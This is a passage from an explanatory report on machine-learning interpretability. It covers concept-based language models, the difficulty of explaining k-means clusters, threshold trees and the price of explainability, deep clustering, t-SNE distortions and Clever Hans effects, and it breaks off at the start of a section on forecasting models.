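- how little the named and unnamed concepts overlap
- how much of each word's score comes from concepts and not from the remainder
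- how well the words that a concept makes more likely match its name

The first three correspond closely to things the models were trained to do. Larger models do them better, which is useful to know but is not independent evidence that people understand those models better.

The third measure also counts named and unnamed concepts together. Suppose the named concepts add 1 to a word's score, the unnamed ones add 6, and the remainder adds 1. The measure is then 7/8, or 0.875, although only an eighth of the score comes from named concepts. Steerling-8B's average was 0.876, and readers can't tell from that figure alone how much of it came from named concepts.

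The match between concepts and words is better evidence, because the small models were not directly trained for it. The match improved mainly with the amount of training text. A language model rated it on a scale from 1 to 5, and Steerling-8B scored 3.77, close to the 3.87 predicted from the small models. A later stage of Steerling-8B's training trained the concepts to favour matching words, so this score is not entirely independent either. But the score was already 3.73 before that stage, which suggests the extra training made little difference.

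Some measures worsened as the large model trained. Its match score peaked near 4 in the first third of the main training run and then declined. The overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose sharply in the last third. Later training reduced this overlap, but it nearly doubled when the researchers taught the model to follow instructions. The trend across models of different sizes therefore doesn't guarantee that more training will make a particular model clearer.

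The researchers also checked that the concepts matter by changing them. When they added a concept's direction to the model's internal activity, the text expressed that concept more strongly than when they asked for it in the prompt, but the writing became less fluent. At first, adding some of the rarer concepts had no effect at any strength, which is why the researchers did the extra training.

A concept can affect the output and still have a misleading name. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Strengthening the concept would change the text as predicted, but a reader who relied on its name would miss part of the reason for the change.

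The researchers say that their method does not make the whole model understandable. It can show that the concept "Mediterranean cuisine" made the word "olive" more likely, but not how the transformer identified that concept in the text. By the definition used in this report, Steerling-8B is still inference-opaque, although people can partly read its last step. Madsen and colleagues expect the concept module to make up less than 1% of the parameters in the largest models, so adding it would take little extra computation, but over 99% of the parameters would remain in the part of the model that the concepts do not explain.

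## Why can clusters be hard to explain when the algorithm is simple?

A *k*-means model is tiny compared with a neural network. With five clusters and 20 input variables, it consists of the coordinates of five centres, which is 100 numbers. The algorithm that finds them can be described in a few lines. Yet an analyst who has used it to group a supermarket's customers may be unable to say what the members of one group have in common, or why a particular customer is in that group and not a neighbouring one.

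### Simple steps, complicated boundaries

*k*-means looks for the *k* centres that minimise this cost, added up over all the data points:

Σ (distance from the point to its nearest centre)²

The usual method, which repeats the two steps described earlier, is called Lloyd's algorithm. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between points and their centres, because points are reassigned only to nearer centres, and a group's average is the position that minimises this total for its points. There are finitely many ways to group the points, so the algorithm eventually stops, though not always at the best grouping.

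*k*-medians minimises the sum of distances instead of squared distances, and calculates each distance by adding the differences on each variable. A customer who differs from a centre by three years of age and two visits a month is at a distance of 5. The best centre for a group is then its median on each variable.

The difficulty comes from the boundaries between clusters. Suppose two *k*-means centres are at (30, 7) and (45, 3), where the first number is a customer's age and the second is visits per month. A customer belongs to the first cluster if

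(age − 30)² + (visits − 7)² ≤ (age − 45)² + (visits − 3)²

The squares of age and visits cancel, which leaves

30 × age − 8 × visits ≤ 1,085

A 37-year-old who visits four times a month scores 1,078 and is in the first cluster. Another who visits twice a month scores 1,094 and is in the second. Neither age nor visits alone explains the difference.

Each boundary is a straight line when there are two variables and a flat surface, or hyperplane, when there are more. *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (Gupta, Pittu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a cluster can have up to *k* − 1 of these boundaries, and each may use every input variable. With five clusters and 20 variables, an exact description of one cluster can take four inequalities with 20 coefficients each. The centre is only 20 numbers, but it describes an average member and does not show where the cluster ends.

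*K*-means puts each customer in the cluster with the nearest centre. This rule correctly explains every assignment, which may be why people usually call *k*-means transparent. But the supermarket can't learn from this what is distinctive about the customers in cluster 3.

### No labels to check against

A model that detects tumours learns from labelled scans, so people know what its outputs mean and can check whether they are right. A clustering algorithm returns only "group 1" and "group 2", and somebody has to work out what the groups mean, if they mean anything. Low variance within the groups shows that they are compact, but *k*-means will also divide evenly spread data that has no natural groups.

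Clusters may not match natural categories even when the data has them. Argov and Wagner (2025), in *SPEX*, compared clusters with known classes using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. *k*-means scored 0.64 on measurements of three iris species and 0.36 on images of handwritten digits.

The analyst's choices can also change the clusters. Consider four customers, two aged 30 and two aged 50. At each age, one visits twice a month and the other 12 times. If *k*-means with two clusters starts from the two 30-year-olds, it groups the customers by visits and stops when the squared distances to the cluster centers add up to 400. If it starts from the two infrequent visitors, it groups all four by age and stops at a sum of 100.

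Grouping by age is therefore better, but only in these units. If the analyst counts visits per year, the visit counts become 24 and 144, and grouping by visits is better. The sum of squared distances to the cluster means is then 400 for grouping by visits and 14,400 for grouping by age. Analysts often rescale all variables to have the same spread, but here that makes the two groupings equally good.

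The number of clusters is another choice. With three, the best solution keeps one same-age pair together and splits the other, and either pair can be the one split. With four, every customer is a cluster and the objective value is zero. The lowest possible objective value never rises as *k* increases, so it does not determine how many clusters there should be.

The measure of distance also affects the clusters. Suppose five customers spend £10 a week, five spend £14 and one spends £22. With two clusters, *k*-means puts the biggest spender alone, because the total squared distance from the cluster means is then 40, compared with 53.3 if the £10 group is separated from everyone else. *k*-medians separates the £10 group instead, because it minimises the total absolute distance from the cluster medians, which is 8 for that grouping and 20 for the other.

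Lv, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *Interpretable Clustering Ensemble* that the number of clusters and the starting centres strongly affect the stability of *k*-means. They combine many clusterings of the same data into one decision tree, choosing each question by how closely its answers are associated with those clusterings. This makes the result depend less on any single run, but the analyst still has to choose the number of clusters.

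### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved that no clustering method can have all three of these properties:

- *Scale-invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same number, as when changing miles to kilometres, leaves the clusters unchanged.
- *Richness*: every possible grouping of the points is the result for some set of distances.
- *Consistency*: moving members of the same cluster closer together, and different clusters further apart, leaves the clusters unchanged.

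Richness, scale-invariance and consistency conflict. Richness means that some set of distances puts all the points in one cluster, and another set puts each point in its own. If we scale the second set down until every distance in it is smaller than the matching distance in the first, scale-invariance requires the points to stay separate. But the same distances could result from starting with the single cluster and moving its points closer together, so consistency requires all the points to stay in one cluster.

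The theorem implies that every clustering method lacks at least one property that seems reasonable, so an analyst can't justify a clustering by saying that the method makes no assumptions. It does not imply that clusters are meaningless or that all methods are equally good. Methods that fix *k* in advance give up richness, but some of them have the other two properties. One such method repeatedly joins the two groups with the closest pair of points until *k* groups remain. The theorem also doesn't address how easily people can describe the resulting clusters.

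### Threshold trees

*Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2020) proposed describing clusters with a *threshold tree*, a decision tree in which each step compares one input variable with one cut-off value. Each end point, or leaf, is a cluster. A tree for five clusters needs only four cuts, such as "age ≤ 40", no matter how many variables there are. By contrast, the boundaries of a single *k*-means cluster could require 80 coefficients.

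The path to a cluster in a decision tree can still be long. Suppose one data point has the value 0 on every variable, and each of the others has a 1 on a different variable and 0 elsewhere. If every point is its own cluster, each cut can separate only one point from the rest, so with 100 clusters it takes 99 cuts to isolate the last point. According to *Explaining Kernel Clustering via Decision Trees* (2024), later work showed that there is no general way to make such trees shallower.

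Dasgupta and colleagues showed that a threshold tree can produce much worse clusters than *k*-means if it is built in an obvious way, by training an ordinary decision tree to predict the *k*-means clusters. Their example has two tight clumps of 500 points, at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and two outliers far above them, at (−2, *v*) and (2, *v*). The best three clusters are the two clumps and the pair of outliers. A standard tree first separates the clumps, because that sorts the most points, but the same cut separates the outliers. With only one cut left, at least one outlier has to share a cluster with a clump. If *v* is 1,000, the total squared distance from the points to their cluster centers is then about a million instead of about 8.

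Dasgupta and colleagues instead start from the centres of a good clustering and repeatedly choose the cut that separates the fewest points from their own centres, until each leaf contains one centre. In the example, their first cut separates the outliers from both clumps.

Even the best threshold tree usually has a higher cost than the best unrestricted clustering, because its boundaries can't be slanted. The *price of explainability* is the largest possible ratio of the first cost to the second, across all data sets. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that for two clusters it is at most 2 for *k*-medians and 4 for *k*-means. For more clusters, they proved upper limits that grow in proportion to *k* for *k*-medians and *k*² for *k*-means, and showed that it must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of *k*.

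### What random cuts guarantee for *k*-medians

A simpler method gives a better guarantee. The *Random Thresholds* algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the centres of a good ordinary clustering and ignore the data points.
2. Choose a cut at random, with equal probability for every position on every variable that would separate at least two centres.
3. Repeat within each region until it contains only one centre.
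4. Assign each data point to the centre in its region.

Gupta and colleagues proved that, for *k*-medians, the expected cost is at most 1 + *H*(*k* − 1) times that of the original clustering, where

*H*(*k* − 1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*k* − 1)

This comes to about 3.08 for five clusters, 3.83 for ten and 6.18 for 100. Some tree must do at least as well as the average, so the price of explainability can't be higher than these values.

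The formula comes from following a single data point. Suppose its own centre is at distance 1, and the other *k* − 1 centres are all at a large distance *D*, each along a different variable. The chance that a random cut separates the point from a centre is proportional to the distance between them. The chance that the first cut removes the near centre is therefore 1/((*k* − 1)*D* + 1), or roughly 1/((*k* − 1)*D*). If the cut removes a distant centre instead, the chance at the next cut is roughly 1/((*k* − 2)*D*), and so on. The total chance of losing the near centre is about *H*(*k* − 1)/*D*. Losing it adds about *D* to the point's distance from its assigned centre, so *D* cancels and the expected increase is about *H*(*k* − 1).

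With five clusters and *D* = 100, for example, the point has about a 2% chance of being separated from its centre and assigned to one at a distance of 100 instead of 1. Its expected distance is about 3.03, just under the limit of 3.08.

Proving that no other arrangement is worse took much more work. Centres can share variables, so one cut may remove several, and a distant centre can be more likely to survive than a closer one.

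Gupta and colleagues also constructed data for which every threshold tree has a high cost ratio. One centre is at zero on every variable, and along each variable there is one data point a single unit away from it. Every other centre has the value 1 on some variables, chosen at random, and 0 on the rest. Each centre has so many points lying exactly on it that a good tree must separate all the centres. To separate a centre from the one at zero, the tree has to cut along a variable where that centre has a 1. The cut also separates the centre at zero from its nearby data point on that variable, and that point has to join a distant cluster. Because the 1s are placed at random, any tree needs many such cuts. The cost ratio is then at least close to ln *k* for large *k*. Since *H*(*k* − 1) grows at the same rate as ln *k*, no other algorithm can guarantee much better results than random cuts when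 there are many clusters.

A particular data set may have a much better tree, but finding that tree can be hard. Gupta and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can always get within a factor of about ½ ln *k* of the best tree, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

### Why *k*-means has a higher price

Because *k*-means squares distances, moving a point to a centre ten times as far away raises its cost a hundredfold, compared with tenfold in *k*-medians. For some data sets, any single cut multiplies the total *k*-means cost by a factor proportional to *k*, so the price of explainability must grow at least that fast.

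Gupta and colleagues proved in 2023 that the worst-case loss from using a tree to explain *k*-means clusters grows no faster than *k* ln ln *k*, where *k* is the number of clusters. The previous limit was *k* ln *k*, which looked plausible because a tree has at least about ln *k* levels and each level might add a loss proportional to *k*. They showed that the loss can't be that large at every level, because a cut that causes such a large loss also divides the centres into much smaller groups, so the losses further down shrink quickly.

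The remaining gap is numerically small, because ln ln *k* is only about 1.5 for 100 clusters and 2.6 for a million. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that the true price is proportional to *k*. The price also depends on the number of input variables. Charikar and Hu showed earlier that with only two, it grows no faster than a power of ln *k*.

In late 2025 Argov and Wagner still gave *k* ln ln *k* as the best general limit. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, March 2026) described new results from Algorithmist, a group of AI agents that propose algorithms, write proofs and review each other's work. The agents proved that an algorithm can achieve the 1 + *H*(*k* − 1) guarantee for *k*-medians without randomness. A cut-off matters only if it changes which points are on each side, so there are finitely many different trees, and the algorithm builds the best one from the best trees for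 smaller regions.

This is practical only when the number of clusters or the number of variables is small. When there are few variables, the guarantee also follows from older work by Bandyapadhyay and colleagues, who found a way to compute the best tree in that case. The agents also extended the *k*-means limit to costs that use higher powers of distance, but none of the results Kulkarni lists narrows the gap for *k*-means itself.

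### Costs on real data

The price of explainability describes the worst possible data, and an analyst's data is rarely that bad. Fleissner, Zarvandi and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models*, looked for a guarantee that depends on how well separated the clusters are. For each pair of clusters, they find the variable that separates the centres best and divide the gap by the typical spread of the data on that variable. The smallest of these numbers, *q*, measures how easy the clusters are to separate with single-variable cuts. Under simple assumptions, including clusters of equal size, their limit on the cost ratio is

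1 + *q* / (e^(*q*/(2(*k* − 1))) − 1)

With three clusters and *q* = 20, a tree's objective value is at most 14% higher than the original grouping's. With ten clusters and the same *q*, the limit is 10.8 times the original's, which is worse than the 3.83 times that random cuts guarantee for any data. The formula is therefore useful only when the separation is large relative to the number of clusters.

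Actual costs were much lower. On wine data with 13 variables and three clusters, the tree's cost was 0.3% higher than that of the original *k*-medians grouping. On breast-cancer data it was 1.5% lower, which is possible because the comparison was with an estimated grouping and not the best one. Random cuts did worse on both, with costs averaging 4% and 6% above those of the original grouping. On artificial data with ten clusters, random cuts almost doubled the cost, while the tree from Fleissner and colleagues did not measurably increase it.

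However, a tree can have a low cost without reproducing the original clusters. If a point's squared distance is 100 from its own centre and 104 from the next one, moving it raises its cost by only 4%. If every point were like this, moving half of them would change the clusters completely but raise the total cost by only 2%.

Argov and Wagner measured agreement directly, again using the adjusted Rand index. These are their results for threshold trees built to match *k*-means clusters, using an algorithm with one of the best guarantees for *k*-means:

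| Data | Input variables | Known classes | Agreement with *k*-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Proteins in *E. coli* | 7 | 8 | 0.87 |
| Dry beans | 16 | 7 | 0.78 |
| Irises | 4 | 3 | 0.77 |
| Handwritten digits | 512 | 10 | 0.42 |
| Photographs (Caltech 101) | 512 | 101 | 0.42 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 512 | 10 | 0.39 |
| Newsgroup messages | 768 | 20 | 0.16 |

One cut reproduced the breast-cancer clusters exactly, but the trees for images and text matched the original clusters poorly. The last four data sets have more variables and, in most cases, more clusters, so the table does not show which of these caused the poorer match. Their variables are also numbers that a neural network computed from each image or message, so a cut on one of them would have no obvious meaning even if the tree matched the clusters perfectly.

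Low agreement matters if the analyst uses the tree to explain the original *k*-means clusters. The tree is then a post-hoc explanation, and agreement measures its faithfulness. If the tree replaces those clusters, it is an interpretable model that describes its own groups exactly.

Argov and Wagner's method, SpEx, can build a tree for any clustering, including one without centres. This helps with shapes such as two interlocking crescents, which *k*-means cuts across because it tends to form compact groups. SpEx links every pair of points in the same cluster, then looks for single-variable cuts that break few links without leaving one side almost empty. It did much better than ordinary decision trees on the image and text data, although for *k*-means clusters the specialised algorithm was usually at least as good.

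### Trees with more leaves

A threshold tree with more leaves than clusters can follow a slanted boundary more closely by approximating the slope with a series of steps. Gupta and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Makarychev and Shan that if the tree may create 10% more clusters than the original, its *k*-means cost ratio grows much more slowly, like a power of ln *k* instead of at least in proportion to *k*.

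If the extra leaves belong to existing clusters, some clusters need more than one explanation. One customer might be in cluster 3 because they are under 30 and visit often, and another because they are over 60 and live nearby. With one leaf per customer, the tree would fit any clustering perfectly but would not show what the members of a cluster share.

More leaves also don't guarantee more meaningful clusters. When Argov and Wagner gave SpEx twice as many leaves as clusters, its agreement with the known classes rose on four data sets, fell on three and stayed the same on one. A tree that follows *k*-means more closely will also copy the ways *k*-means differs from those classes.

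Another option is to let each question use several variables. Argov and Wagner cite work showing that such a tree can match any *k*-means clustering exactly. But its questions then involve weighted sums like 30 × age − 8 × visits, which are what made the clusters hard to explain.

### Describing one cluster at a time

An analyst can also keep the original clusters and look for a short rule that fits most members of each. *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (Ofek and Somech, 2024) describes a tool that does this for any clustering algorithm. The tool divides each numerical variable into ranges, searches for combinations of conditions that most members of a cluster meet, and discards combinations that also fit too many points outside the cluster.

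One of their examples describes a cluster of 373 people in census data with the rule that a person is aged 16 to 48, has an education level between 4 and 13, and is not listed as a husband. The rule fits 370 members, a *coverage* of 99%. It also fits 20 people from other clusters, so 5% of the 390 people it fits are errors. *Conciseness* is one divided by the number of conditions, here 1/3.

Ofek and Somech tested Cluster-Explorer on 98 clusterings from five algorithms. They scored each explanation by averaging its coverage, its conciseness and the share of people it described correctly. Cluster-Explorer averaged 0.84 and an ordinary decision tree 0.58. The score strongly favours short rules. Even a perfectly accurate rule gets only 0.83 if it has two conditions. The tool's highest coverage of a cluster averaged 82%, which leaves nearly a fifth of the members without an explanation on average.

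Twelve people with experience of data analysis also rated explanations from 1 to 7. They gave Cluster-Explorer's rules an average of 5.9, and gave explanations that showed a typical member near the cluster's centre an average of 1.7. The participants saw coverage and error rates for the rules but not for the typical members, which may have widened the gap. Nobody tested whether they could use either explanation to predict which cluster a new person would join.

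The shape and number of clusters both affected the results. The tool scored 0.91 on *k*-means clusters but 0.77 on those from affinity propagation, an algorithm whose clusters can have more irregular shapes. In a separate test on artificial data with 10 to 70 clusters, the scores fell as the number of clusters rose, reaching 0.59 at 70. Ofek and Somech excluded clusterings with poorly separated clusters from both tests, so the rules would probably be worse for data with less distinct clusters.

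## What changes when an unsupervised model learns its own features?

Cluster-Explorer can describe a cluster by age because the census data has a column for age. An image's input variables are instead the brightness values of individual pixels, and one pixel means little by itself. Distances between points are also less informative when there are very many variables, because they become nearly the same for every pair.

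*Deep clustering* uses a neural network to turn each input into a shorter list of numbers, then groups the lists. Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces*, applied it to blood cells as follows:

1. They trained an *autoencoder* whose encoder compresses the activity levels of 1,000 genes into 64 numbers, and whose decoder tries to rebuild the original 1,000 from them.
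2. They used the encoder alone to convert new cells into lists of 64 numbers. The *latent space* is the space of all such lists.
3. They ran *k*-means in the latent space with three clusters.

### Two layers of opacity

The boundary between two *k*-means clusters is flat in the latent space. In the original variables, it can bend wherever a unit in the encoder switches on or off. Suppose an encoder turns each of a shop's customers into a single number,

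*h* = ReLU(age − 40) + 2 × ReLU(visits − 6)

and *k*-means puts everyone with *h* above 10 in cluster 2. This single cut-off becomes three rules in the original variables:

- Customers who visit six times a month or less are in cluster 2 if they are over 50.
- Customers aged 40 or under are in cluster 2 if they visit more than 11 times.
- All other customers are in cluster 2 if age + 2 × visits is more than 62.

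The blood-cell encoder has 640 ReLU units, so it could have up to 2⁶⁴⁰ on-off patterns. It also has about 586,000 parameters, while the three cluster centres consist of only 192 numbers.

The encoder is therefore opaque for the same reasons as other neural networks, and each of its 64 numbers may mix several features, for example through superposition. The clusters are also hard to interpret because they have no names, and a threshold tree in the latent space could describe them only with cuts on those numbers. According to *Deep Sprite-based Image Models* (2026), clusters of abstract image features similarly make a method's results and failures very hard to interpret.

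Biologists can still go back to the original variables and test which genes differ between clusters, but ordinary statistical tests are misleading for this. If an analyst calls the tallest 50 of 100 people one cluster and the rest another, the clusters will differ in height even if the heights form no natural groups. Mizui and colleagues correct for this by comparing the observed difference only with other values of the difference that would have produced the same clusters.

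When all the cells were of one type, ordinary tests flagged 426 to 717 of the 1,000 genes as different, depending on the pair of clusters, while the corrected tests flagged 34 to 99. Tests at the usual 5% level would flag about 50 even if no gene differed. With three types of cell, the corrected tests still flagged 279 to 699 genes, compared with 452 to 732 without the correction. However, these tests show only that the clusters differ in a gene, not that the encoder used that gene to separate them. They also require an encoder trained on separate data.

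### What two-dimensional maps can hide

Analysts often check a latent space by plotting it in two dimensions. Schlegel, Tavares and Seidl (2025) write in *Towards Explainable Deep Clustering for Time Series Data* that such plots help verify that a model has found a sensible separation. The most popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to place neighbouring points close together.

t-SNE starts by calculating how strongly each point *i* counts every other point *j* as a neighbour:

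affinity = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2*σ*ᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ² / 2*σ*ᵢ²)

Here *d* is the distance between two points. The analyst chooses roughly how many neighbours each point should have, and the program sets *σ*ᵢ to match. It then moves the points on the page until the affinities calculated from their new positions are close to the original ones.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) showed in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that very weak clusters can produce the same plot as strong ones. Adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of t-SNE's affinity formula by the same factor, so the affinities do not change. Suppose that points are 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart between clusters. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 9 to 1,001 and 1,009, so the distances become about 31.64 and 31.76. Points in different clusters were three times as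 far apart as points in the same cluster, and now they are only 0.4% further apart, but t-SNE can produce the same plot for both data sets.

Bergam and colleagues built an "impostor" of this kind from real measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and its plot looked almost the same as the original's. The order of the distances had not changed, so the plot was still a fair guide to which cells were most alike. It was misleading about how separate the groups were. (The same property can be useful, because random noise in many variables also adds a similar amount to every squared distance.)

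A plot can also hide clusters that exist. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points in two clusters, with 2,000 variables per point, and added one point at their average. The clusters disappeared from the plot. If each variable has a standard deviation of 1 within a cluster, two points in that cluster are typically about 63 apart, but each is only about 45 from the centre. The added point was therefore the nearest neighbour of most of the others.

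t-SNE provably can't show a point as extremely far from all the rest, however extreme it is in the data. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, its plot mixed the 50 fraudulent records with the others, while a simpler linear method kept most of the fraudulent ones separate.

UMAP had similar problems in those experiments, although adding a single point did less damage. The results also depend on settings that the analyst chooses. According to *Cluster and then Embed* (2025), lowering one t-SNE setting makes clusters look more distinct, and raising it emphasises the connections between them.

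Earlier work proved that t-SNE separates clusters that are far enough apart in the data. But clusters that look separate in a plot may not be separate in the data, so analysts still need to measure distances in the latent space itself. Even an accurate plot shows only which inputs the encoder places close together, not why it places them there.

### Right for the wrong reasons

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's gestures. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for the same problem in networks that had learned their features without labels for the task. One was PubMedCLIP, which learned to match radiology images with their captions. (The captions are a kind of guidance, so some researchers might not call this unsupervised.)

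A linear classifier was trained on PubMedCLIP's features to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Its training data combined 2,552 older X-rays of people without Covid-19, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with 440 X-rays from a mixed collection on GitHub, of which 272 showed Covid-19. On 140 test images, its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to positive and negative cases, was 88.6%.

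The results behind this average differed greatly between the sources. The classifier was right about all 45 negative images from the NIH, but it wrongly reported Covid-19 in 10 of the 25 negative images from GitHub (40%). With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues examined why PubMedCLIP treated two X-rays as similar. It represents each image as a list of numbers, and the similarity of two images is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. A method called BiLRP divides this similarity among pairs of image regions:

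1. For each number in the first image's list, it works backwards through the network, dividing the number at each layer among the units that contributed to it. This shows how much came from each region of the image.
2. It does the same for the second image.
3. It multiplies the contribution of every region in one image by that of every region in the other.
4. It repeats this for every number in the lists and adds up the results.

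Suppose one of these numbers is 5 for the first X-ray, with 4 coming from printed text and 1 from the lungs. For the second X-ray it is 3, with 2 from text and 1 from the lungs. Their product is 15. Pairing text with text contributes 4 × 2 = 8, pairing lungs with lungs contributes 1 × 1 = 1, and pairing text with lungs contributes the remaining 6.

In the real X-rays, the similarity between Covid-19 cases came mainly from text printed on both images. Kauffmann and colleagues could find this without knowing which hospital or collection an image came from. They conclude that this reliance on text explains the high false-positive rate, because text on the GitHub negatives differed from text on the NIH negatives.

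BiLRP is itself a post-hoc method, so its results need checking. The researchers checked them more thoroughly for ordinary photographs than for X-rays. CLIP, the general model from which PubMedCLIP was developed, seemed to recognise garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the photograph. When the researchers added a similar logo to pictures of all eight types of truck, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and over half the errors were other trucks misclassified as garbage trucks. Removing ten of the network's internal channels that responded most to text brought accuracy back to 85.0%. The researchers report no such repair for PubMedCLIP, so the evidence that text caused its mistakes is less direct.

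SimCLR and Barlow Twins made a different mistake, focusing on the people holding fish instead of the fish. Both models learn by recognising that two crops come from the same photograph, and a person in the middle appears in many crops. Barlow Twins' accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% on photographs with people in them, reweighted so that a person's presence was a weaker clue to the species. The accuracy of a comparable network trained on labelled images fell only from 86.2% to 84.2%. The researchers therefore blame the training method more than the data.

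### A defect detector with no hidden layers

A model does not need to be deep to have this problem. Kauffmann and colleagues also tested D2Neighbors, which looks for manufacturing defects by comparing a photograph with stored photographs of good products. Its score is

softmin over *j* of ‖*x* − *u*ⱼ‖²

where *x* is the new image, *u*ⱼ is a stored one, and softmin is a smoothed version of the minimum. A high score means that even the most similar good products look different. The detector has no hidden layers and learns no features of its own.

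The model did surprisingly well on five types of product, including bottles, pills and wood. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found, was 0.92. The researchers then split the score it gave each image by location and by fineness of detail. Much of each score came from the defect, but some came from fine detail elsewhere, such as wood grain or toothbrush bristles.

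Ordinary tests did not reveal this reliance because the test photographs had the same fine detail. When the researchers shrank new photographs with a better method, which smooths out speckle, the F1 score fell to 0.80. The detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, even though the image quality had improved.

A rough calculation shows how smoothing new images can make the detector miss a defect. Each image contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If speckle makes each number differ by 0.05 from the one in the stored image, the total squared difference is about 376. A defect that changes 1,000 numbers by 0.5 adds 250, for a score of 626, so a detector with a threshold of 500 finds it. If smoothing removes the speckle from the new image but not from the stored ones, the speckle's contribution might halve to 188. The same defect then scores 438, and the detector misses it.

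Depth gave no clear advantage or disadvantage. The score of PatchCore, which uses a deep pretrained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 after the same change. Blurring all images before training and testing largely solved the problem for both detectors. On the new photographs, D2Neighbors then reached an F1 score of 0.93 and PatchCore reached 0.96.

The earlier paper *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) also found the effect in both simple and deep detectors. It subtracted the accuracy of each detector's explanations from its detection accuracy, using images in which people had marked the real defects. The largest gap was 63 points for a simple distance-based model, on images of wood, and 76 points for a deep model, on images of toothbrushes.

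D2Neighbors has a short formula, but it also has to store its training images, which would come to about 30 million numbers for 200 images. Anyone can read the formula and, once they think to look, see from it what causes the failure. So even a short, fully understood rule can produce right answers for reasons nobody has noticed.

### Judging explanations without labels

The defect study could check explanations against marks people had made on the images. Clusters have no such marks, so researchers use indirect measures, each of which can miss something.

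*Fidelity* is how well a simple model, such as a decision tree, reproduces the cluster assignments. Suppose an encoder groups X-rays by the text printed on them, which is different at each hospital. A tree that splits only on hospital name would reproduce every cluster perfectly but would not show that the encoder used the text. The rule-based measures that Ofek and Somech use, such as coverage, have the same weakness.

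*Stability* is whether the clusters survive small changes to the data. *SCULPT* (2025), a tool for analysing particle measurements, adds noise equal to 5% of each variable's standard deviation, clusters the data again, and treats an adjusted Rand index above 0.8 as a sign of robust clusters. But *k*-means with two clusters will keep cutting a long, evenly filled rectangle in half even though the data has no separate groups, and clusters based on printed text could be just as stable.

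Ablation gives more direct evidence about what a network uses. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) groups the internal activity of language models into clusters, removes a cluster's direction from that activity, and measures how much the model's confidence changes. On news articles, removing directions found by *k*-means changed confidence by 0.718 in RoBERTa but only 0.010 in a LLaMA model. The paper's own method scored 0.726 and 0.028. The scores differ far more between models than between methods, so a single score is hard to interpret without a comparison on the same model.

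Experts can judge whether an explanation makes sense, but a sensible explanation may still be wrong about the model. An expert would probably accept "signs of pneumonia" as the description of a Covid-19 cluster, even if the encoder had used the text.

Combining the measures is not straightforward either. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that criteria meant to measure faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently. An explanation may therefore score best because of the criterion chosen.

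### Making learned clusters interpretable

Schlegel and colleagues found that most research on explaining deep clusters of time series still treats interpretability as an add-on. Some methods build it in, including one that learns short characteristic patterns, called shapelets, and groups series by how closely they match each pattern. An analyst can then describe a cluster as the series that contain pattern A but not pattern B, although this may miss subtler differences that a deep network would capture.

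Another method, T-DPSOM, arranges clusters of intensive-care patients on a grid, with similar clusters next to each other. Doctors can follow a patient's path across the grid as the patient's condition changes. The grid makes the relationships between clusters easier to see, but the network that places patients on it remains opaque.

In *Generative Kernel Spectral Clustering*, Winant, Achten and Suykens (2025) explain clusters by generating examples. They train an encoder and decoder together and encourage each cluster to lie along its own direction in the latent space. With three clusters, the directions are 120 degrees apart. The decoder then turns points along each direction into images. Points beyond any real example produce images that exaggerate whatever is typical of the cluster. In clothing images, trouser legs became more distinct and the shoulder straps of a dress more prominent.

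These generated images are easier to interpret than a list of latent numbers, but Winant and colleagues tested the method only on simple images of digits and clothes, and judged the explanations by eye. The decoder is also a neural network, so an odd detail in a generated image could come from the decoder rather than from a difference between the clusters.

*Explainable Novel Category Discovery in Semantic Concept Space* (2026) instead groups images by their scores on concepts that people can read, much like the concept bottlenecks described earlier, and describes each new category by the ten concepts with the highest average scores. However, the highest-scoring concepts are not always the most distinctive. If "fur" and "four legs" score highly in two groups of animals, they will appear in both descriptions and won't explain why the groups are separate. The descriptions also depend on the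 network scoring each concept for the right reasons, which PubMedCLIP failed to do with Covid-19.

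## How do forecasting models become opaque, and what does the complexity buy?

Forecasts are much easier to check than clusters because a shop that forecasts next week's sales can measure its error a week later, while a shop that groups its customers never learns what the right groups were. Forecasting is also a good field for comparing models, because formulas with one parameter and networks with over 300 million are used for the same task.

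### Exponential smoothing and ARIMA

*Simple exponential smoothing* corrects its last forecast by a fixed share of the error:

new forecast = old forecast + *α* × (latest value − old forecast)

Suppose a bakery expected to sell 100 loaves, sold 110, and uses a smoothing constant *α* of 0.3. Its next forecast is 103. Applying the rule every day gives the latest value a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the next 0.147, and so on. The ten most recent values carry 97% of the weight. The bakery can also work out in advance that the forecast will cover 30% of a lasting jump in sales after one day, 51% after two and 97% after ten.

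Versions for data with a trend and seasons have up to two more constants, and keep running estimates of the slope and each month's usual deviation. These versions have more parts to inspect, but an analyst can plot each one separately.

*ARIMA* models (autoregressive integrated moving average) also use their own past errors. Here is one for monthly sales:

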